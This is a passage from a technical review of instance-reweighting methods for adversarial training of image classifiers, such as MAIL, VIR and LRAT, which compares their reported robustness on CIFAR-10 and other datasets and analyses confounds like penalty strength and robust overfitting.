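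The number of values the score can take also seems to matter little. Wang and colleagues replaced the sigmoid in MAIL-TRADES with a step function that gives a weight of 0.8 to inputs at or below a chosen margin and 0.2 to the rest. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.30%, compared with 50.60% for the sigmoid. This weakens the objection that κ takes too few values, at least when the weights are this mild.

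A hinge function, which gives some inputs a weight of exactly zero, did much worse, at 43.40%. As printed, the formula gives zero weight to the inputs with the smallest margins, so the poor result may come as much from ignoring these fragile inputs as from using zero weights at all.

Replacing the probability margin with the logit margin lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 50.60% to 49.20%. Wang and colleagues prefer probabilities because logit margins can differ in scale between classes. The result counts slightly against using the logit margin in training, even though Ngnawé and colleagues found that it tracks attack distance. The lower accuracy may be due more to tuning than to the choice of margin, because logit margins cover a much wider range and the same slope would produce far more extreme weights.

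### Why the same scores help TRADES and not standard adversarial training

One possible reason is that the weights apply to different parts of the loss in the two methods. In MAIL-AT, the weighted adversarial loss is the entire loss, so an input with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing to training. In MAIL-TRADES, the same input still contributes its full natural loss. Fakorede and colleagues, who reran MAIL, suspect the same neglect of low-weight inputs in MAIL as in GAIRAT.

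Results with MART support the same conclusion. MAIL-MART applies its weights to the adversarial classification loss and not to the KL term. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.40% to 47.20%, although the paper lists the same slope and bias for MAIL-MART as for MAIL-TRADES, so the steepness of the weights is a less complete explanation. But natural accuracy rose by 1.8 points, so the weights may have shifted the balance between natural and robust accuracy in the opposite direction.

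TRADES also seems to make the weights less sensitive to the attack used in training. Wang and colleagues generated training examples with PGD, CW or the KL attack from TRADES. With TRADES as the base loss, AutoAttack accuracy stayed between 49.90% and 50.60% across the three attacks. With standard adversarial training, it was 44.22% for PGD, 37.20% for CW and 32.10% for the KL attack. The network given standard adversarial training on CW examples had 65.55% accuracy under PGD-100, 28 points more than under AutoAttack, which strongly suggests gradient masking.

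There is also a theoretical argument for weighting only the KL term. Yang, Kong and Kim (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, prove that

$$\text{robust error} \le \text{natural error} + P\big(F(x) \ne F(x') \text{ and } p_y(x') < \tfrac12\big),$$

where $x'$ is an allowed version of $x$ that changes the prediction if any does. An input whose true class keeps more than half the probability can't be misclassified, so the second term leaves it out. Their method, anti-robust weighted regularization (ARoW), replaces the change of prediction with the KL divergence and the condition on $p_y(x')$ with the smooth weight $2(1 - p_y(x'))$. The KL divergence is not an upper bound on the event it replaces, as they acknowledge, so the trained loss no longer carries the guarantee.

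ARoW gives A a weight of 0.90, B 1.60 and C 1.50. B counts 1.8 times as much as A, almost exactly the ratio in MAIL-TRADES. On ResNet-18, ARoW improved robustness over TRADES without lowering natural accuracy. It reached 82.53% natural accuracy and 51.33% under AutoAttack, compared with 82.41% and 49.63% for TRADES.

Some of the gain comes from ARoW's use of slightly softened labels. With ordinary labels on WRN-34-10, it still beat TRADES by 1.0 point in natural accuracy and 0.7 under AutoAttack. Both methods used *weight averaging*, which averages the network's parameters over many points in training. Without it, ARoW was 2.1 points ahead in natural accuracy and 0.2 behind under AutoAttack. Mild weights on the KL term thus appear to improve the trade-off a little, though not always by raising robust accuracy.

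### Whether the TRADES baseline was a fair one

MAIL-TRADES lost natural accuracy and gained robustness, but raising the penalty strength β in plain TRADES has the same effect. The comparison is informative only if both networks had the same β or similar natural accuracy. Their natural accuracies differ by more than two points on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues give β = 5 for MAIL-TRADES but no value for the baseline, and their instructions for running the code don't make it clear.

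Other results make it plausible that the baseline used a weaker penalty. Its natural accuracy of 84.00% is between those Zhang and colleagues measured for a TRADES ResNet-18 at β = 1 and β = 5. MAIL-TRADES, at 81.84%, almost matches their network at β = 5. This is only weak evidence, because other training settings also affect natural accuracy.

Even with the same β, weighting would make the penalty stronger because the weights average 1 and inputs with large weights tend to have large divergences. For A, B and C, the MAIL-TRADES weights raise the total KL penalty by about 9%. A fair test would compare MAIL-TRADES with TRADES at several values of β and check whether MAIL-TRADES does better at equal natural accuracy.

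When Yang and colleagues doubled the penalty strength in ARoW from 2.5 to 5, natural accuracy on ResNet-18 fell by 2.8 points and AutoAttack accuracy rose by 1.7. If that ratio roughly holds for MAIL-TRADES, its loss of natural accuracy would account for about 1.3 points of its 2.5-point gain in AutoAttack accuracy. Yang and colleagues' own TRADES network, trained at a penalty strength of 6, beat MAIL-TRADES in natural accuracy and came within one point of its best AutoAttack figure, although their network had the benefit of weight averaging.

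The half-point gain on WRN-32-10 is smaller than the effect of some routine training choices. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that changing only the weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, raised a TRADES WRN-34-10's accuracy under AutoAttack to about 54%, roughly a point above the original network.

An independent rerun found no robustness gain at all. Liu and Chan (2022), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness From The Perspective of Effective Margin Regularization*, trained WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10. The last two rows of each group add their own regulariser, EMR, explained below:

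| Method | Natural | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.35% | 52.30% | 50.31% |
| MAIL-AT | 86.96% | 54.53% | 45.07% |
| Standard adversarial training + EMR | 85.74% | 54.62% | 52.20% |
| MAIL-AT + EMR | 87.33% | 56.00% | 46.25% |
| TRADES | 82.95% | 56.17% | 52.19% |
| MAIL-TRADES | 84.82% | 54.69% | 51.97% |
| TRADES + EMR | 83.03% | 56.89% | 52.73% |
| MAIL-TRADES + EMR | 85.37% | 56.21% | 53.29% |

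MAIL-AT lost more than five points under AutoAttack, far more than in the original paper. MAIL-TRADES gained 1.9 points of natural accuracy and lost 0.2 under AutoAttack, the opposite of what Wang and colleagues found. A flaw in the rerun could explain part of MAIL-AT's loss. Liu and Chan used a held-out set of 2,000 images to select the baseline networks but tested MAIL at the last epoch, where robust overfitting is usually worse.

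Liu and Chan propose that MAIL's weights work less well because the probability margin depends on the scale of the logits. With two classes and a logit gap of 1, the probability margin is 0.46. Doubling all the logits raises the margin to 0.76, so MAIL lowers the weight, although the decision boundary hasn't moved. Dividing the logit gap by the size of its gradient removes this dependence and gives the linear estimate of distance described earlier, here in Euclidean length.

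Their regulariser, effective margin regularization (EMR), discourages large logit gradients during training so that the margin behaves more like a distance. It raised AutoAttack accuracy by 1.2 points for MAIL-AT but by 1.9 for standard adversarial training, so the scale of the logits can't be the main reason for MAIL-AT's deficit. With EMR, MAIL-TRADES beat TRADES in both natural and AutoAttack accuracy. Without EMR, it did not beat TRADES in both measures in any of the four comparisons by Wang and colleagues or in the rerun.

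### When PGD and CW disagree about which inputs are fragile

A better score may not be enough if an image's fragility depends on the attack. Gao and colleagues concluded that it does, because the images most vulnerable to PGD differed from those most vulnerable to CW. The difference appeared both in a GAIRAT network and in one from standard adversarial training, so GAIRAT's weights did not cause it.

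Their measurements may exaggerate the mismatch, because they scored the two attacks differently. They used the true-class probability on the adversarial example for PGD, but the probability margin on the adversarial example (PM-adv) for CW. These scores can rank inputs differently even when both attacks produce the same output. For example, an input whose true class has probability 0.40 and whose next most likely class has 0.10 is fairly vulnerable by the first score but fairly safe by the second.

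The proposed remedy, LRAT, weights each image's PGD loss and CW loss separately, by $2\sqrt{1 - v}$, where $v$ is the score on the corresponding adversarial example. If the two weights add up to less than a constant $C$, the shortfall becomes the weight of an extra loss term for that image.

The formula reweights both within each image's set of adversarial examples and between images, though Gao and colleagues describe it as doing only the first. An image with a true-class probability of 0.20 under PGD gets a PGD weight of 1.79, while one with a probability of 0.90 gets 0.63, and the CW weights don't necessarily offset the difference. LRAT is better understood as a much gentler form of reweighting between images, combined with training on two attacks.

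| Network | Method | PGD-20 | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard adversarial training | 51.16% | 49.74% | 48.57% |
| ResNet-18 | LRAT | 53.01% | 50.49% | 48.60% |
| WRN-32-10 | Standard adversarial training | 53.13% | 52.26% | 46.21% |
| WRN-32-10 | LRAT | 55.01% | 53.72% | 46.13% |

LRAT improved accuracy under both attacks used in training but did not change accuracy under AutoAttack. A version for TRADES gained 0.01 to 0.09 points under AutoAttack, and LRAT lost 0.2 points on SVHN.

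It is unclear how much of the gain under PGD and CW comes from the weights. The ablation compares weighted PGD examples, weighted CW examples and weighted combinations of the two, but it doesn't include a network trained on both attacks with equal weights. Training on CW examples could by itself explain the better CW results.

It is also unclear whether the minimum weight caused the 0.8-point AutoAttack gain that came with it. The minimum, $C$, was only 0.1, and the sum of the two weights falls below that only if the true class keeps roughly 99.9% of the probability under both attacks. Unless many training images met this condition, the minimum seldom applied, and some of the gain may be variation between runs.

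Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement under AutoAttack is minor. They attribute this to the same mismatch, since AutoAttack finds weaknesses that neither training attack reveals. They recommend training on several attacks that work in different ways, but this adds computation to each training step, and LRAT already has to run two attacks on every image.

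## Weighting by the gap between natural and adversarial predictions

GAIRAT and MAIL each rank inputs by a single score. Vulnerability-aware instance reweighting (VIR), which Fakorede and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023, combines the true-class probability on the natural input with the gap between the natural and adversarial predictions, measured by their KL divergence.

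Adding VIR to standard adversarial training left accuracy under AutoAttack almost unchanged, while adding it to TRADES raised that accuracy by between 1.4 and 4.4 points, depending on the dataset and network. But the TRADES version also seems to apply a much stronger penalty than the baseline, so the gain may not come entirely from the choice of which inputs to emphasise.

### How VIR computes a weight

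Fakorede and colleagues expect an attack to destroy more of the evidence in some images than in others. The true-class probability doesn't show that loss, so they use the KL divergence to measure it. The weight is

$$\omega(x) = \alpha\, e^{-\gamma\, p_y(x)} \cdot \mathrm{KL}\left(f_\theta(x) \,\|\, f_\theta(x')\right) + \omega_0.$$

The exponential is the confidence term, which grows as the true-class probability falls. The constant γ sets how fast it grows, and α scales it. The constant $\omega_0$ (β in the original) is the lowest weight any input can get, since neither the exponential nor the divergence can be negative.

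Training runs for 115 epochs. Every weight is 1 during the first 75, and the learning rate falls tenfold at epoch 75 and again at epoch 90. From epoch 76, the algorithm processes each batch as follows:

1. Add a little random noise to each image and attack it with ten steps of PGD.
2. Compute the network's outputs on the natural image and on the adversarial example.
3. Calculate the confidence part from the natural output and the divergence from both outputs.
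4. Multiply the two and add the floor.
5. Update the network on the sum of the weighted losses.

The divergence in the weight is treated as a constant, so no gradient passes through it. Otherwise the network could reduce its loss by shrinking the example weights.

VIR-AT multiplies the whole adversarial loss by the weight. VIR-TRADES multiplies only the KL term, as MAIL-TRADES does. The two versions also use different constants: α = 7, γ = 10 and a floor of 0.007 for VIR-AT, and α = 8, γ = 3 and a floor of 1.6 for VIR-TRADES. For the three example inputs, this gives:

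| Input | Natural true-class probability | KL divergence | VIR-AT weight | Scaled to average 1 | VIR-TRADES weight | Scaled to average 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (kept under attack) | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.0073 | 0.70 | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| B (lost under attack) | 0.90 | 1.17 | 0.0080 | 0.77 | 2.23 | 1.16 |
| C (already wrong) | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.0160 | 1.53 | 1.77 | 0.92 |

VIR-AT and VIR-TRADES use the same formula, but VIR-AT gives the largest weight to C and VIR-TRADES to B. B's divergence is about 17 times C's, while natural confidence is lower for C. In VIR-AT, where γ = 10, the lower confidence multiplies C's weight by 148 relative to B's, which easily outweighs the difference in divergence. In VIR-TRADES, where γ = 3, the factor is only 4.5, so the gap between natural and adversarial predictions determines the order.

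For these inputs, both sets of weights vary far less than those of GAIRAT or MAIL-AT. In VIR-AT, C counts only 2.2 times as much as A. But VIR-AT can still give confident mistakes large weights. Suppose an attack changes the output from (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) to (0.02, 0.95, 0.03). VIR-AT then gives the input a weight of 0.10, 14 times that of A, even though the attack hardly changed the output. Mislabelled images can therefore get large weights, as they do in GAIRAT. VIR-TRADES gives the same input a weight of 1.76, equal to that of A.

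Fakorede and colleagues added up the weights in each CIFAR-10 class while training ResNet-18. Cats had the largest total and cars the smallest in both versions.

They also give a theoretical argument for using the true-class probability, based on the two-cloud model of Xu and colleagues. The more spread-out class in that model has a higher natural error, and they conclude from this that a network's class probability can estimate how vulnerable a single example is. But their proof compares only the average errors of the two classes, without an attack. It doesn't establish anything about differences between images of the same class, so the case for VIR rests on its experimental results.

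### Results on four datasets

The CIFAR-10 figures are means of four runs:

| Network | Method | Natural | PGD-100 | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard adversarial training | 84.12% | 51.58% | 51.75% | 47.92% |
| ResNet-18 | VIR-AT | 84.59% | 56.42% | 52.18% | 48.21% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 83.56% | 52.07% | 52.26% | 48.32% |
| ResNet-18 | VIR-TRADES | 82.03% | 54.86% | 53.11% | 51.03% |
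| WRN-34-10 | Standard adversarial training | 86.17% | 54.45% | 55.17% | 51.90% |
| WRN-34-10 | VIR-AT | 87.13% | 59.82% | 56.11% | 51.94% |
| WRN-34-10 | TRADES | 85.20% | 54.81% | 56.02% | 53.09% |
| WRN-34-10 | VIR-TRADES | 84.95% | 57.56% | 56.92% | 54.55% |

VIR-AT gained about five points under PGD on both networks. Under AutoAttack it gained only 0.29 and 0.04 points, less than the standard deviation between baseline runs (0.35 and 0.28). But it avoided the losses of earlier methods. In the same ResNet-18 experiments, GAIRAT lost 15 points and MAIL-AT lost 3.7. VIR-AT also had slightly higher natural accuracy than the baseline on both networks.

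Still, PGD overestimates VIR-AT's robustness more than the baseline's. On ResNet-18, VIR-AT's accuracy is 8.2 points higher under PGD-100 than under AutoAttack, compared with 3.7 points for standard adversarial training. There is a similar warning sign on WRN-34-10, where VIR-AT's accuracy under Square Attack is 60.51%, only 0.7 points above its accuracy under PGD-100, compared with 5.7 points for the baseline. This smaller gap is a change in the same direction as the reversal that exposed GAIRAT, though it isn't a reversal itself.

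VIR-TRADES doesn't have this problem, and it does seem to be more robust than the TRADES network it was compared with. The difference between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack on ResNet-18 hardly changed. Accuracy also rose under two other strong tests, by 2.2 points under FMN, an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and by 2.6 points under an ensemble called MDE. The gains under CW (0.9 points) and Square Attack (1.1 points) were smaller.

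The AutoAttack results on the other datasets, all with ResNet-18, follow the same pattern:

| Dataset | Standard adversarial training | VIR-AT | TRADES | VIR-TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 24.75% | 24.73% | 24.83% | 26.25% |
| SVHN | 45.94% | 45.91% | 45.64% | 50.06% |
| TinyImageNet | 18.06% | 18.42% | 16.81% | 18.68% |

The clearest example of a gain that exists only under PGD is on SVHN, where VIR-AT raised accuracy by almost seven points under PGD-100 but lowered it by 0.03 points under AutoAttack. VIR-TRADES had its largest AutoAttack gain on SVHN, but its natural accuracy fell from 92.14% to 89.24%. Its natural accuracy also fell on CIFAR-100, by 1.5 points.

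On TinyImageNet, VIR-TRADES raised robust accuracy, and also raised natural accuracy by two points. But TRADES was a weak baseline, since it did worse than standard adversarial training under AutoAttack. Without any of these weights, MART reached 19.23%, higher than either version of VIR.

### What each part of the weight contributes

Fakorede and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the two parts of the weight separately:

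| Weight | Natural (AT) | PGD-100 (AT) | AutoAttack (AT) | Natural (TRADES) | PGD-100 (TRADES) | AutoAttack (TRADES) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.12% | 51.58% | 47.92% | 83.56% | 52.07% | 48.32% |
| Confidence part only | 84.35% | 54.50% | 45.48% | 77.95% | 54.21% | 49.95% |
| Gap only | 83.90% | 51.17% | 47.95% | 86.59% | 49.71% | 46.77% |
| Full weight | 84.59% | 56.42% | 48.21% | 82.03% | 54.86% | 51.03% |

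They conclude that TRADES needs both parts of the weight. But the runs with only one part also leave out the floor, so each differs from the full-weight run in two ways.

For standard adversarial training, they also tried multiplying the gap by the confidence part without a floor, which separates the effect of the confidence part from that of the floor. The gap alone gave 47.95% accuracy under AutoAttack. Multiplying by the confidence part lowered this to 47.32% but raised accuracy under PGD-100 from 51.17% to 57.20%. Adding the floor raised AutoAttack accuracy to 48.21% and lowered PGD-100 accuracy by 0.8 points. The confidence part therefore mostly improves accuracy under the attack used in training, and the floor prevents the loss under AutoAttack.

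The weights for A and C suggest why the floor matters. The floor reduces C's weight from 34 times A's to 2.2 times. With the confidence part alone, C's weight is 148 times A's, and AutoAttack accuracy drops to 45.48%, not far above MAIL-AT's. This is consistent with the evidence from GAIRAT that neglecting the safer inputs does harm.

With TRADES, the gap alone has an effect that follows from the formula. The loss contains the divergence multiplied by a weight that is itself the divergence, held fixed. The gradient is then

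$$\mathrm{KL} \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathrm{KL} = \nabla_\theta \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}^2\right),$$

so training behaves as if the penalty were half the squared divergence. For an input with a divergence below 1, this has a smaller gradient than the ordinary penalty at the same coefficient. Of the three example inputs, only B is above 1, and most images in a robust network are probably below it. A weaker penalty should raise natural accuracy and lower robust accuracy, and both happened.

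A weak TRADES penalty can also lead to gradient masking. Li and colleagues saw this at β = 1 in one of six runs on CIFAR-10 and two of three on TinyImageNet. The gap-only network shows no sign of masking, because its accuracy is much higher under Square Attack (54.97%) than under PGD.

The confidence part alone lowered the natural accuracy of TRADES by 5.6 points. It gives C a weight of 2.41 and A and B 0.54 each, so it concentrates the penalty on inputs that are difficult for the network or that it misclassifies. Because the KL term does not use the label, a large weight on misclassified inputs may make those mistakes harder to correct.

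### Whether VIR-TRADES mainly applies a stronger penalty

Unlike GAIRAT and MAIL, VIR doesn't seem to rescale its weights to average 1, since the published equations and pseudocode contain no such step. With a minimum weight of 1.6 and a coefficient of 5, VIR-TRADES therefore applies a penalty strength of at least 8 to every input after the burn-in. The strengths for A, B and C are 8.8, 11.2 and 8.8, whereas the TRADES baseline used 4 on ResNet-18 and 6 on WRN-34-10.

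VIR-TRADES thus changes both how strongly training penalises unstable outputs overall and which inputs it penalises most. The first change may explain much of the gain, but this is an inference from the formulas, not a finding by Fakorede and colleagues. Their implementation may have rescaled the weights, but their paper doesn't link to any code that would show this.

Their own tests of different settings support the inference. With α = 1 instead of 8, the weights for A, B and C are 1.62, 1.68 and 1.62, which is close to treating all inputs alike:

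| VIR-TRADES setting | Weights for A, B and C | Natural | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES baseline (strength 4) | none | 83.56% | 48.32% |
| α = 1, γ = 3, floor 1.6 | 1.62, 1.68, 1.62 | 82.10% | 50.08% |
| α = 7, γ = 3, floor 1.6 | 1.74, 2.15, 1.75 | 82.05% | 50.52% |
| α = 8, γ = 3, floor 1.6 (reported) | 1.76, 2.23, 1.77 | 82.03% | 51.03% |
| α = 8, γ = 1, floor 1.6 | 2.59, 5.41, 1.97 | 81.05% | 49.89% |
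| α = 8, γ = 3, floor 2.0 | 2.16, 2.63, 2.17 | 80.86% | 50.56% |

Nearly equal weights account for 1.8 of the 2.7 points gained under AutoAttack and almost all of the loss in natural accuracy. Weighting inputs differently can therefore explain only about one point of the gain, and even that is uncertain because going from α = 1 to α = 8 also raises the average weight of the three inputs by 17%. Half of the remaining gain comes from the step between α = 7 and α = 8, which barely changes the weights. The reported setting is also the best of those tried, and selecting it this way tends to overstate the gain.

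Pushing the strength further doesn't help, as the last two rows show. Plain TRADES behaves similarly. *SOAR* (2020) contains a test of 10 penalty strengths on CIFAR-10 with a small residual network, which *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), where the same figures appear, identifies as ResNet-10. Four of the results are:

| TRADES penalty strength | Natural | PGD-100 |
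|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80.20% | 42.12% |
| 5 | 78.39% | 44.11% |
| 9 | 75.61% | 45.19% |
| 15 | 72.80% | 44.63% |

Robust accuracy peaked at a strength of 9, close to where VIR-TRADES operates and well above its ResNet-18 baseline.

But a stronger penalty doesn't explain all of the improvement. In that test, raising the penalty from 5 to 9 increased accuracy under PGD-100 by 1.1 points and lowered natural accuracy by 2.8. VIR-TRADES increased accuracy under attack by 2.8 points and lowered natural accuracy by only 1.5, though on a larger network. On TinyImageNet its natural accuracy even rose, which a stronger penalty alone would not normally cause.

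A later baseline from the same research group supports the same conclusion. In *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024) trained a TRADES ResNet-18 that reached 82.65% natural accuracy and 48.96% under AutoAttack. VIR-TRADES is 2.1 points more robust than this network and only 0.6 points lower in natural accuracy. The comparison is approximate because the two networks were trained with different learning rates and weight decay.

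The run with nearly equal weights also beat that later baseline by 1.1 points under AutoAttack. This suggests that the timing of the penalty may matter as well as its strength. VIR-TRADES trains with a penalty of 5 for 75 epochs, then raises it to 8 or more just after the first cut in the learning rate, when robust overfitting often begins. A late increase might help even if every input had the same weight.

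On WRN-34-10, where the baseline penalty was closer to that of VIR-TRADES, AutoAttack accuracy rose by 1.5 points, about half as much as on ResNet-18, and natural accuracy fell by 0.25 points. Better tuning of plain TRADES narrows the gap further. The retuned WRN-34-10 from *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* had about 54% accuracy under AutoAttack and 85.5% natural accuracy, compared with 54.55% and 84.95% for VIR-TRADES.

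The scale of the weights plays a different role in VIR-AT because there is no separate natural loss to balance. Weights near 0.01 shrink the entire loss, so they act like a lower learning rate combined with a relatively stronger weight decay. This doesn't seem to affect AutoAttack accuracy much. Raising the floor from 0.007 to 0.1 makes the weight of A 14 times as large and nearly removes the differences between A, B and C, but accuracy stayed at about 48.2%. (One of these figures may be a copying error, since the same pair of CW and AutoAttack results appears for both floors in different tables.)

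Across the 11 settings of VIR-AT with a floor, AutoAttack accuracy ranged from 47.70% to 48.25%, a range that includes the 47.92% of standard adversarial training. Accuracy under PGD-100 varied more, from 53.52% to 56.68%. Tuning the weights of VIR-AT therefore changed the network's robustness to PGD but had little effect on its robustness to stronger attacks.

### Controls that would separate strength from the choice of inputs

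A *matched-strength control* would train a network with plain TRADES on the same schedule as VIR-TRADES, with a penalty of 5 up to epoch 75 and then 5 times the average VIR weight. If that network did as well as VIR-TRADES, the penalty's strength and timing would be enough to explain the gain.

A *shuffled-weight control* would compute the VIR weights as usual, then assign them at random to the images in each batch. The average and spread of the weights would stay the same, but an image's weight would be unrelated to its vulnerability. If VIR still outperformed a network trained this way, that would be evidence that it matters which inputs get the large weights.

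Neither control matches the strength exactly, for the same reason as with MAIL-TRADES. The VIR-TRADES weights make the total penalty for A, B and C about 10% higher than equal weights with the same average would, so researchers would need to run each control at several strengths.

Nobody appears to have published either control for VIR or an independent rerun of the method. The closest comparison concerns a different kind of weight. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a network's output on an adversarial example to match a corrected target. They obtain the target by perturbing the image to make the network more confident and then subtracting part of the background's contribution to the logits. The amount subtracted depends on whether a helper network classifies the background as helpful or misleading.

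They compared three ways of setting these amounts on CIFAR-10 with WRN-28-10:

| Weights | Natural | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed for all images | 83.51% | 52.99% |
| Averaged within each class | 84.62% | 53.73% |
| Set for each image | 85.92% | 54.56% |

The last two rows are close to a matched-strength control. The share subtracted is a linear function of the score, so averaging the scores within a class leaves the average share unchanged. The extra 0.83 points therefore can't come from subtracting more or less background overall. The match isn't exact, because a second loss term also uses the score and its average strength can differ between the two versions.

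This is some evidence that setting weights image by image can help for reasons other than strength. But the score measures the background's influence, not vulnerability to attack, so the result doesn't directly apply to VIR.

### Later work from the same group and others

The 2024 method of Fakorede, Atsague and Tian gives a different reason to doubt VIR. It adds a term that rewards a large spread between the true class's probability and those of the other classes. The term applies only to adversarial examples that the network still classifies correctly, so it would be added to the loss for A but not for B or C. VIR-TRADES does nearly the opposite by giving B the largest weight.

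Yet the two methods perform almost equally on ResNet-18. TRADES with the new term reached 82.04% natural accuracy and 50.80% under AutoAttack, compared with 82.03% and 51.03% for VIR-TRADES. With standard adversarial training, the new term raised AutoAttack accuracy by 1.6 points, a gain that VIR-AT did not achieve. Other training settings differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they show that a network can be this robust without extra weight on the inputs that fail.

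That paper's main comparisons include MAIL but not VIR. The other 2024 paper by Fakorede and colleagues, which changes each input's attack budget instead of its loss weight, also omits VIR from its main comparisons. *Vulnerable Data-Aware Adversarial Training*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, continues the general idea with a margin-based score. It applies the score to fast adversarial training, a family of methods that require less computation, on the grounds that inputs far from the decision boundary add to the computation and matter less for robustness.

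### Gap weighting with synthetic training data

The experiments so far used only the original training images. Fakorede and colleagues also trained a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs with 20 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, following the recipe in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023):

| Method | Natural | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 91.56% | 66.23% | 62.42% |
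| VIR-AT | 92.69% | 67.98% | 62.95% |
| TRADES | 90.33% | 65.74% | 63.03% |
| VIR-TRADES | 89.73% | 67.23% | 64.31% |

The synthetic images improve robustness far more than the weighting does. With them, plain TRADES on a smaller network is about ten points more robust than the WRN-34-10 trained without them. VIR-TRADES adds another 1.3 points of robustness but loses 0.6 points of natural accuracy.

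VIR-AT gained half a point under AutoAttack and 1.1 points of natural accuracy. The AutoAttack gain is small but several times the standard deviation between runs (about 0.1), unlike the gains on the original CIFAR-10 images.

VIR-TRADES probably still applied a stronger penalty than its baseline. The recipe uses a TRADES penalty of 5 on CIFAR-10. If Fakorede and colleagues kept that value for the baseline, the VIR-TRADES penalty was at least 1.6 times as strong once its weights took effect. They don't state the baseline's penalty for this experiment or the epoch at which the weights began.

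The penalty's strength may matter less in this setting, however. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) reports that with large networks and generated images, lowering the penalty to 3 or 4 hardly changes accuracy under AutoAttack. In a variant of TRADES that replaces the KL divergence with a squared error, a WRN-28-10 had 61.04% accuracy at a strength of 3 and 61.51% at 4. These results don't cover the range of 8 to 11 in which VIR-TRADES operates, but if the effect is similarly small there, a stronger penalty would account for less of the 1.3-point gain.

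Training on so many images also limits how the weights could help. With more than a million synthetic images, the recipe draws one fifth of each epoch's 50,000 images from the original data and the rest from the synthetic set. Over 400 epochs, that makes 16 million draws from 20 million synthetic images, so the network sees a typical synthetic image once or not at all. Weighting therefore can't help by emphasising the same difficult synthetic image repeatedly until the network learns it. Any benefit from emphasising fragile synthetic images must come from something they share with other images.

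## Whether fragile inputs should count for more or for less

GAIRAT, MAIL and VIR all give more weight in training to the inputs that are hardest to defend. Other researchers think these inputs cause robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy falls late in training while the training loss keeps improving. If they are right, giving fragile inputs more weight should make the overfitting worse.

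### Two explanations of robust overfitting

*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* argues that images the network already defends well come to dominate training. The paper tracks κ, the number of attack steps each training image withstands, during standard adversarial training of a ResNet-18. The number of well-defended images jumps when the learning rate first falls, at epoch 30, and keeps growing afterwards. According to the paper, most of each update then reinforces what the network has already learned, and the few images that PGD still breaks have too little influence.

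Cross-entropy limits this effect even without weights, because the gradient of an image's loss with respect to its true-class logit has a magnitude of one minus its true-class probability. Input B, whose probability under attack is 0.20, has a gradient as large as those of 80 images with a probability of 0.99 added together.

In the paper's ResNet-18 experiments, GAIRAT ended with lower robust test error and higher robust training error than standard adversarial training, as expected if it reduced overfitting. The WRN-32-10 results are less clear. From the best checkpoint to the last, accuracy under PGD-20 fell by 5.2 points with standard adversarial training and by about 4 with GAIRAT. Under the stronger PGD+, GAIRAT's decline was no smaller, at 5.3 points against 5.2.

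Liu and colleagues blame the hard inputs instead. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by average adversarial loss over a full training run, then took the 10,000 easiest, the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 at random, with 1,000 per class in each set. They trained a ResNet-18 on each set for 200 epochs and tested each network on the full test set.

PGD training on the easiest images caused no robust overfitting, and on the random images it caused the usual amount. Training on the hardest images failed and overfitted even more severely, and Liu and colleagues rule out poor optimisation as the reason. Hard images were far less harmful in training without attacks or with single-step FGSM, where even the hardest set gave non-trivial test accuracy. The overfitting also became more severe as the perturbation budget grew.

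This shows that a network can't become robust from hard images alone, but not that hard images do harm when the other 40,000 are present. Another experiment in the same paper tested that more directly by adding images in order of difficulty, starting with the easiest. Networks trained on more images were more robust, but only with early stopping. The hard images were therefore useful, and the harm came from training on them for too long.

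Liu and colleagues also trained on the full dataset and tracked the loss in ten groups of increasing difficulty. The loss fell fastest in the easiest group early in training and in the harder groups late in training, as robust test error rose. The timing fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the easy images have little loss left by then and any late improvement has to come mostly from harder ones, whatever causes the overfitting.

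### A linear model of hard training data

Liu and colleagues support their explanation with a theoretical analysis of a linear classifier with two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each input comes from one of $K$ components. Inputs from component $k$ have mean $y\,r_k\,\eta$, where $\eta$ is a fixed unit vector, and random noise of the same size in every direction is added to this mean. If $r_k$ is small, the two classes overlap and the component is hard. The attack can move an input by a Euclidean distance of up to ε.

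They first prove that if a linear classifier can separate the training data even under attack, adversarial training converges to the direction with the largest margin on the natural inputs. They then train on inputs from component $l$ only and test on all components, where component $k$ makes up a share $p_k$. If the inputs have far more dimensions than there are training examples, the robust test error is, with high probability,

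$$R(r_l, \varepsilon) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\, \Phi\big(r_k\, g(r_l) - \varepsilon\big), \qquad g(r) = \sqrt{C_1 - \frac{1}{C_2 r^2 + o(r^2)}},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are positive constants. Easier training data means a larger $r_l$, which raises $g$ and lowers the error.

Suppose two equally common components have $r$ = 1.5 and $r$ = 3, $C_1 = C_2 = 1$, and the small correction term is zero. Without an attack, the error is 7.2% after training on the hard component and 4.0% after training on the easy one. Under an attack with ε = 0.5, the errors rise to 15.5% and 9.5%. The attack nearly doubles the gap between them, from 3.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

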